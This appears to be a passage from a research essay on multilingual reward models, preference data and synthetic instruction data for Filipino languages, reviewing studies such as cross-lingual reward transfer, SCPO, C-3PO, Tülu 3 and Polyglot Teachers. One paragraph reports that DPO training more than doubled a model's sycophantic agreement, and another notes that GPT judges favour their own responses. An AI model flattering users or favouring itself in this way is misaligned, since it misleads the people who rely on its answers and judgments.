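FilBench tests language models and has no preference pairs for testing reward models, so it can't show whether a reward model for Filipino needs preferences from Filipinos. The strongest evidence that local preference data may be unnecessary comes from Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*. They machine-translated 86,000 English preference pairs into Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese. They then trained classifier reward models on each version, starting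 from two small multilingual models, and tested them on translations of RewardBench.

The reward models trained on English beat those trained on the test language in all eight comparisons, by about four points on average. The table shows their lead, calculated from the published category scores, on the full test and on the three categories other than Reasoning.

| Test language | Llama 3.2 3B, all categories | Llama 3.2 3B, without Reasoning | Qwen2.5 3B, all categories | Qwen2.5 3B, without Reasoning |
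|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 | +3.5 | +2.6 | +1.8 |
| Italian | +6.0 | +4.9 | +3.2 | +3.1 |
| Korean | +4.3 | +1.4 | +4.3 | +1.7 |
| Chinese | +4.6 | −2.8 | +2.8 | −1.8 |

Much of the English-trained models' advantage comes from code and mathematics, where the right answer doesn't depend on the speaker's culture. In Chinese, they led by 26.7 and 16.9 points on Reasoning but trailed by 14.0 and 11.1 points on Chat. The result is still impressive in the other three languages, where English training also helped outside Reasoning.

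Hong and colleagues think that English training does less damage to what the multilingual model already knows. They compared each model's internal representations of the same passage in five languages. Training on Korean made the five representations much more alike, while training on English changed them least. They also used the English-trained reward models to select preference pairs for DPO training of a 7-billion-parameter assistant. In every language, the assistant did at least as well as when reward models trained on that language selected the pairs.

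English-derived labels don't directly favour the models trained on English, since the models trained on machine translations learned from the same labels. The English-trained models' advantage is that they learned from original English text. The test is also machine-translated, which might be expected to help the models trained on translations, so it is more notable that they did worse.

However, the comparison uses English labels, so it can't show that Koreans and English speakers want the same answers. No reward model in the study learned from Korean speakers' choices, and one that had would have lost points wherever Koreans disagree with the English labels. The study is still good evidence that the ability to recognise a better answer carries over from English, and that translating English preference data is a poor substitute for this transfer.

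### Preferences from seven countries

Testing that requires preferences from people in different places. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak et al., 2026) uses PRISM, a dataset in which people from many countries talked with language models about controversial topics and rated the responses. The paper trains separate reward models for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada with a method called SCPO.

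SCPO starts from an existing "global" reward model. It first discards the pairs on which the global model already agrees with the person from the country, and then weights the rest by the size of the disagreement:

$$W = \min\left(e^{(r_c - r_r)/\beta},\ 1\right)$$

Here $r_c$ and $r_r$ are the global model's scores for the responses the person chose and rejected, and $\beta$ controls how fast the weight falls. With $\beta$ at 1, a pair has a weight of 0.37 if the global model scores the chosen response one point lower than the rejected one, and 0.05 if the gap is three points. Oh and colleagues reason that a small disagreement is more likely to reflect a subtle cultural difference, while a large one is more likely to reflect an error or an extreme view.

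They tried this with two global models: a small older one from OpenAssistant and the Tülu 3 reward model. The table shows how often the resulting reward models agreed with people from the same country who were not in the training data, averaged over the seven countries.

| Training on the country's preferences | OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6 | 62.6 |
| All pairs, equal weights | 62.1 | 62.9 |
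| All pairs, SCPO weights | 61.1 | 63.0 |
| Only disagreeing pairs, equal weights | 46.9 | 39.1 |
| Only disagreeing pairs, SCPO weights | 62.7 | 61.4 |

With tuned settings, SCPO brought the OpenAssistant model to 63.4. Tülu 3 reached 62.6 without country data, which added less than half a point. A better general reward model therefore helped almost as much as training on each country's preferences. Local data may matter more where countries differ more, but on PRISM individuals seem to differ from each other much more than countries do.

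The size of the disagreement supports this reading. The OpenAssistant model disagreed with Australians and Canadians on about 40% of pairs, and it is hard to believe that so many of their choices reflect a national culture. Oh and colleagues caution that some disagreements may be annotator errors and that identifying authentic cultural values would take ethnographic work.

SCPO's weighting also has the drawback that if people in a country really hold a strong preference that the global model lacks, the pairs that express it get the least weight. Like the M-RewardBench check, it treats a large departure from the reference as a probable mistake. All the PRISM data in the study are in English, so Oh and colleagues warn against assuming that their results hold for Spanish in Chile and Mexico or Hebrew in Israel.

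### When the language stands in for the person

PRISM records where people live, while M-RewardBench varies only the language. Where people live doesn't always determine which language they use, since a Filipino may write to an assistant in both English and Tagalog. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (Resck, Augenstein and Korhonen, 2026) studies what happens when a model is told the user's nationality but the language changes. In its opening example, a model told that the user is British answers a question about literature with Shakespeare in English and Cervantes in Spanish.

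They tested three models on 391 multiple-choice items about everyday life, each in eight languages. When the user's nationality wasn't stated, agreement across languages ranged from a kappa of 0.31 for the smallest model to 0.58 for the largest. Stating it raised these figures only to 0.32 and 0.62 on average. Agreement was lower among languages with less data, such as Indonesian and Persian. In the models' later layers, answers shifted towards the country stereotypically associated with the prompt's language.

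Their remedy, C-3PO, takes its preferences from the model itself. The model answers a question in all eight languages. The most common answer becomes the chosen response in every language if at least two languages share it and no other answer ties with it. The rejected response is a different answer, where possible the one the model gave in that language. DPO training on these pairs raised kappa by 0.07 to 0.10.

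As Llama 3.1 8B gained this consistency, the share of its answers that matched the user's stated nationality fell from 49.9% to 43.1%, and its accuracy on cultural questions about the countries in the training data fell from 69.8% to 62.0%. A softer version of the consensus rule recovered most of the loss. The other two models changed much less.

Resck and colleagues warn that someone could use the same training to impose one culture's answers on every language. They recommend the training only where the user's culture is stated explicitly, because otherwise it is often appropriate to adapt the answer to the language. Consistency across languages, which M-RewardBench measures with kappa, is therefore desirable for a mathematics problem but not always for a question about food or manners.

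## Making training data, from Tülu 3 to Polyglot Teachers

Tests such as M-RewardBench and FilBench can show that a model is weak in a language, but fixing that requires training data. On his home page, Miranda names preference data as his main contribution to Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, another open Ai2 model. He scaled it up with a pipeline in which language models write the responses and another language model judges them. Earlier in 2024, he studied how chosen and rejected responses differ in existing datasets.

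### Distance between chosen and rejected responses

For a blog post in March 2024, Miranda took five preference datasets and converted each response into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers computed so that similar texts get similar lists. He then measured the cosine distance between the two responses in each pair:

$$d = 1 - \frac{v_c \cdot v_r}{\lVert v_c \rVert \, \lVert v_r \rVert}$$

Here $v_c$ and $v_r$ are the embeddings of the chosen and rejected responses. The distance is 0 if they point in the same direction, and it can't exceed 2.

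In three of the datasets, several responses to the same prompt can be ranked, and lower-ranked responses tended to be further from the top one. The correlation between rank and distance was 0.78 for both summaries and answers to requests for simple explanations, and 0.82 for Nectar, a set of ranked chatbot answers.

So responses that rank far apart also tend to read differently. But the distance between two responses is the same whichever one was chosen, so it can't be used to tell which is better. The distance may also partly reflect which models wrote the responses. Nectar includes responses from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B, and the two GPT models probably rank closer together and write more alike. Miranda called the experiment "really just a curiosity".

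He also tried HelpSteer, which separately scores qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and found similar distances for each. This is weak evidence because many responses had tied scores, and he wasn't confident in how he had processed them. His practical interest was in synthetic data, since he thought it would be easier to generate pairs that differ by a set distance than pairs that differ in quality.

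### The Tülu 3 preference pipeline

The Tülu 3 team built preference pairs based on response quality, using a pipeline adapted from UltraFeedback. They collected prompts, some from the model's instruction finetuning and some new. For each prompt, they drew four models at random from a pool of 22, ranging from Falcon 7B to GPT-4o, and had each write a response. GPT-4o then rated every response from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The team used the response with the highest average as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages.

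For example, if the averages are 4.75, 4.5, 3.75 and 2.5, the first response is chosen and any of the other three can become the rejected one. The gap can range from 0.25 to 2.25 points, but the finished pair doesn't record it.

For some prompts, one of the responses came from the instruction-finetuned Tülu 3 model itself. This makes the data on-policy, so DPO can correct mistakes the model makes. To measure the effect, the team built three datasets from the same prompts. One had no responses from the model, one had such a response in every pair, and one mixed the two kinds so that each model contributed equally. Including on-policy data raised the average benchmark score. Even so, only 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs in the final 8B mix are labelled on-policy.

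The number of different prompts also mattered. When the team expanded UltraFeedback from 64,000 to 383,000 pairs by recombining responses to the same prompts, the average score hardly changed. Their final mix, with many more prompts, beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points for the 8B model and 3.3 for the 70B model.

### A model in place of the annotator

In this pipeline, the preferred response is the one GPT-4o rated higher on four qualities the team had selected. No person chose between the responses, so the data don't show whether Filipinos would have preferred a different one.

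The choice of judge made little difference to the benchmark results. The team had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the resulting DPO models' average scores ranged from 56.6 with Llama 3.1 70B as judge to 57.3 with GPT-4o. But most of the benchmarks test knowledge, reasoning, precise instruction following or safety, so differences in the judges' taste would hardly affect the scores.

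In another test, the team kept the prompts of three existing datasets but replaced the responses and labels with ones from the pipeline. The new versions produced better models, even though people had labelled two of the originals, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. This doesn't show that GPT-4o judges better than people do, because the responses changed too.

GPT-4o also judged its own responses. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT judges give higher scores to their own responses and those of related models, even after controlling for quality. If all 22 models were equally likely to be drawn, GPT-4o wrote one of the four responses for about 18% of the prompts, which limits the direct effect. But the bias may affect other models' responses too, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models that behave like them.

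According to *Olmo 3* (2025), when Ai2 later tried to update the pipeline with better models to generate responses, its first attempts brought no gain, probably because the chosen and rejected responses were now both good. The team redesigned the judging to preserve the contrast between them. It also added pairs that need no judge, because a large model writes the chosen response and a very small one writes the rejected response. Miranda contributed instruction data for tool use to Olmo 3.

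*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) shows that such pairs can help even if both responses are worse than what the model being trained would write. DPO on pairs from weaker models raised Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's average score from 63.9 to 64.5, but instruction finetuning on the chosen responses alone lowered it to 56.1. This supports Miranda's hunch that a controlled difference could replace a quality judgment, although the difference here is in model strength, not in the distance between texts.

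Pairs made this way can also teach unintended behavior. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7B OLMo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO. Training only on pairs judged by a GPT model led to less sycophantic agreement than training only on the large-versus-small pairs, so the judge seems to have helped in this case.

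### Instruction data first for Filipino

A month after Tülu 3 came out in November 2024, Miranda argued in his essay on priorities for Filipino NLP that instruction data should be collected before preference data. Instruction finetuning usually brings large gains, and a laboratory with a decent grant can afford to finetune a 7-billion-parameter model. Researchers can also contribute data from their own fields, as they did with SciRIFF, a set of questions about scientific papers that became part of Tülu 3's training data.

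He wrote that preference data takes more annotation effort and needs stronger models that already work in Filipino. In the Tülu 3 pipeline, for example, if all four models write poor Tagalog, even the best response will be poor, and the judge must also know Tagalog well enough to identify it.

The delta learning results weaken this argument a little, since DPO can use weak responses. But those results come from English, where the models being trained were already strong. They also suggest that weak responses do the most harm during instruction finetuning, so putting instruction data first makes its quality especially important.

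Quality was already a problem in the Aya dataset, which Miranda considered the best available. It had about 1,460 examples in Tagalog, and most of its 4.12 million Cebuano examples were translations or came from the Cebuano Wikipedia, which a bot had largely written. Miranda wanted 100,000 to 400,000 examples, ideally spread evenly over the major Philippine languages, and suggested writing new ones, translating English ones or converting existing datasets.

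### From hand-made to synthetic data

Miranda's earlier work had relied on careful annotation by hand. In *Do large language models work on Tagalog?* (Miranda, 2023), he compared prompted language models with small models trained on labelled Tagalog data. GPT-4 scored 65.9 at finding names of people, organisations and places, while his own small model scored 90.3. The small models were also better at detecting hate speech and classifying tweets about dengue. He suggested using language models to help annotators instead of relying directly on the models' answers.

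In July 2024, he still argued for what he called artisanal resources, which are small and built for a specific purpose by people who know the language (Miranda, in *Guest lecture @ DLSU Manila*). He also hoped to combine his work on preferences with his work on languages, but wanted to avoid conclusions such as "People from country A prefers B." By December, he wrote that multilingual models' gains from more data had changed his perspective "somewhat".

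His recent writing gives synthetic data a larger role. In *Multilinguality at the Edge*, Miranda, Hu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 232 papers on multilingual models and models for phones and other limited hardware, and found that synthetic data was common in deployed systems. Small models are more sensitive to noise in their training data, so carelessly choosing the model that writes the data can hurt their performance. They warn that synthetic data is not a simple solution for languages with fewer than about ten million tokens of text or no written tradition, and recommend involving speakers of those languages.

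In his May 2026 essay, Miranda compares his preferred approach to the jeepney, the Philippine minibus that began as a surplus American army truck. Filipinos stripped the trucks down and rebuilt them for local needs, and he thinks researchers can do the same with synthetic data. He plans to post-train a strong multilingual model in Tagalog, Cebuano, Ilokano, Hiligaynon, Bikol and Kapampangan, using data from scraping, native speakers and synthesis. He adds that training a new model may not be worthwhile for a need that the next ChatGPT or Claude release would meet.

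### Ten teachers in six languages

Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026), in *Polyglot Teachers*, compared ten models as teachers, meaning models that write instruction data for training a smaller student. The languages were Arabic, Czech, German, Spanish, Indonesian and Japanese. Each teacher wrote 10,500 examples per language, a third by each of three methods:

- Generate: write a new prompt and response after seeing a few examples.
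- Translate: translate an English prompt and answer it in the target language.
- Respond: answer an existing prompt in the target language.

The team repeated this three times and finetuned OLMo 3 7B on each dataset. Further experiments brought the total to 240 students.

The Polyglot Score combines the quality of the data, $I$, with the performance of the student, $E$:

$$I = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[z(d_x) + z(d_y) + z(-\log(1+\text{PPL})) + z(R)\right]$$

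$$E = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{b} \frac{s_b^{\text{student}} - s_b^{\text{base}}}{s_b^{\text{reference}} - s_b^{\text{base}}}, \qquad \text{Polyglot Score} = z(I+E)$$

The function $z$ expresses a value as a number of standard deviations above or below average. In the first formula, $d_x$ and $d_y$ are the average distances between prompts and between responses, so more varied data scores higher. PPL is perplexity, which is high when the untrained student model assigns the responses low probability, and $R$ is a rating from 1 to 5 by the reward model M-Prometheus 14B.

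In the second formula, $s_b$ is a score on benchmark $b$. The three benchmarks are Global-MMLU Lite for cultural and factual knowledge, M-RewardBench for chat and M-GSM for mathematics. The reference is Ai2's instruction-finetuned version of OLMo 3 7B. If the base scores 40, the reference 60 and the student 50, the student has recovered half the gap and gets 0.5. Values above 1 mean the student beat the reference, and negative values mean it scored below the base.

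The table lists all ten teachers, with ratings and student gains averaged from the published results for each language.

| Teacher | Parameters (billions) | Polyglot Score | M-Prometheus rating (R) | Student gain (E) | Student gain without Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 | 0.726 | 4.14 | 0.95 | 1.16 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 32 | 0.706 | 4.04 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 0.595 | 4.07 | 0.72 | 1.07 |
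| Command A | 104 | 0.546 | 4.14 | 0.85 | 1.52 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 | 0.469 | 3.84 | 0.54 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o mini | Undisclosed | 0.461 | 3.70 | 0.84 | 1.43 |
| Granite 4.0 | 3 | 0.312 | 2.94 | 1.14 | 1.05 |
| Granite Micro | 0.4 | 0.304 | 3.42 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 | 0.140 | 3.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | −0.356 | 2.24 | 0.76 | 1.08 |

Miranda and colleagues conclude that a model's size alone doesn't make it a good teacher. Llama 3.1 70B is the clearest example, since it scores well below Gemma 3 4B and its students gained the least. A regression also showed no significant effect of size, but with only nine models of known size, it could easily have missed an effect.

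### How far the ranking depends on the measures

The order at the top is less certain. Granite 4.0 ranks first by student gain alone, although M-Prometheus gave its data one of the lowest ratings. Granite's lead comes from Arabic, where its students gained 1.57 and every other teacher's students did worse than the base model. Without Arabic, Command A, the largest of the ten teachers, is the best.

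Miranda and colleagues tested other weightings of $I$ and $E$ and found the ranking stable. The standard score correlated at 0.89 with a score based on student gain alone. But they calculated this over all 60 combinations of teacher and language, which raises the correlation because German scores high and Arabic low under either measure. When the results are averaged over languages first, the correlation between the two rankings of the ten teachers falls to about 0.49.

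M-Prometheus makes up only a quarter of $I$. The team chose it because it does well on benchmarks aligned with human judgments, which they took as a sign that it agrees with native speakers. Pombal, Yoon and colleagues (2025) report more mixed results in *M-Prometheus*. On M-RewardBench, the 14B version scores 79.5%, slightly below the 80.8% of the Qwen2.5 model they built it from. On MM-Eval, which consists mostly of untranslated data, it scores higher than that model, 77.3% to 68.2%.

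Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the non-English training data for M-Prometheus. The general feedback data covers English, French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi, none of which is among the six languages in *Polyglot Teachers*. Additional examples of rated translations cover four of those six (Czech, German, Spanish and Japanese), but not Arabic or Indonesian. M-Prometheus's ratings in Arabic and Indonesian therefore depend most on what the model had learned before this training.

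M-RewardBench makes up a third of $E$. The students take it as a multiple-choice test, picking the better of two responses, so it measures their ability to judge chat responses rather than write them. Because its labels are derived from English, a student also gets no credit for learning local preferences that differ. The published results combine the three benchmarks, so readers can't recalculate the ranking with M-RewardBench left out. In Czech, seven of the ten teachers have the same student gain, 0.538, so the ranking there depends almost entirely on the data measures.

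Repeating the comparison with other student models gave similar rankings, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.87. Gemma 3 27B came second or third with each of the four 4B to 8B base models, so it is a safe choice even if it isn't always the best one.

From these results, the team also recommends choosing a teacher from the same family as the student. Qwen 3 8B, for example, was the best teacher for its own base model. However, the score itself partly favors such pairings, because the base model is used to calculate perplexity, which will probably be lower for text from a closely related model. This raises $I$ even if the student learns nothing extra.

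The advice on methods is weaker. The team recommends Respond or Translate for languages with fewer resources and reports gains of up to 459% over an equal mix of the three methods. Percentages mean little for a score that can be near zero. For example, Aya's reported 355% gain in Arabic is a rise from −0.058 to 0.148 with Translate. Respond lowered the score to −1.349.

A separate experiment gives better guidance on translation, and it suggests that a good teacher can't make up for unnatural prompts. When Gemma 3 27B translated the English prompts and answered them, the average score was 1.36. When a small version of the translation model NLLB translated the prompts and Gemma answered them, the average fell to 0.80, about the same as when NLLB translated everything (0.85).

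### The Tagalog test

The team then tested its advice on Tagalog using FilBench. FilBench uses neither M-Prometheus nor M-RewardBench, although most of its Cultural Knowledge questions come from the same exam as Global-MMLU Lite. The team finetuned the Gemma 3 4B base model on 10,000 examples from different sources. Public Tagalog data gave a score of 47.2, data from GPT-4o mini 47.7, and data from Gemma 3 27B 49.5. Increasing the Gemma 3 27B data to 25,000 examples added only 0.2 points. Gemma 3 27B itself scores 55.2.

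Data from Aya Expanse gave a slight improvement over GPT-4o mini, and switching to Gemma gave a larger one. The team attributes the larger gain to using a teacher from the same model family as the student. But Tagalog is not among the 23 languages Aya officially supports, so Gemma may write better Tagalog than Aya does.

One author, a native speaker and so presumably Miranda, rated 50 examples from each teacher on a scale of 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written each one.

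| Teacher | Fluency | Cultural accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 2.80 | 2.74 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 2.48 | 3.32 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.10 | 4.22 |

These are one person's ratings, but the differences between Gemma and the other two are large. The ratings support choosing Gemma for Tagalog and suggest that the gain came more from its better data than from its being related to the student model. They also show that a teacher can score well in other languages and still write awkward Tagalog, as Aya did.

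For languages with very little data, Miranda and colleagues recommend combining synthetic data with targeted collection. The study tested only one of the six Philippine languages in Miranda's May 2026 plan, Tagalog.
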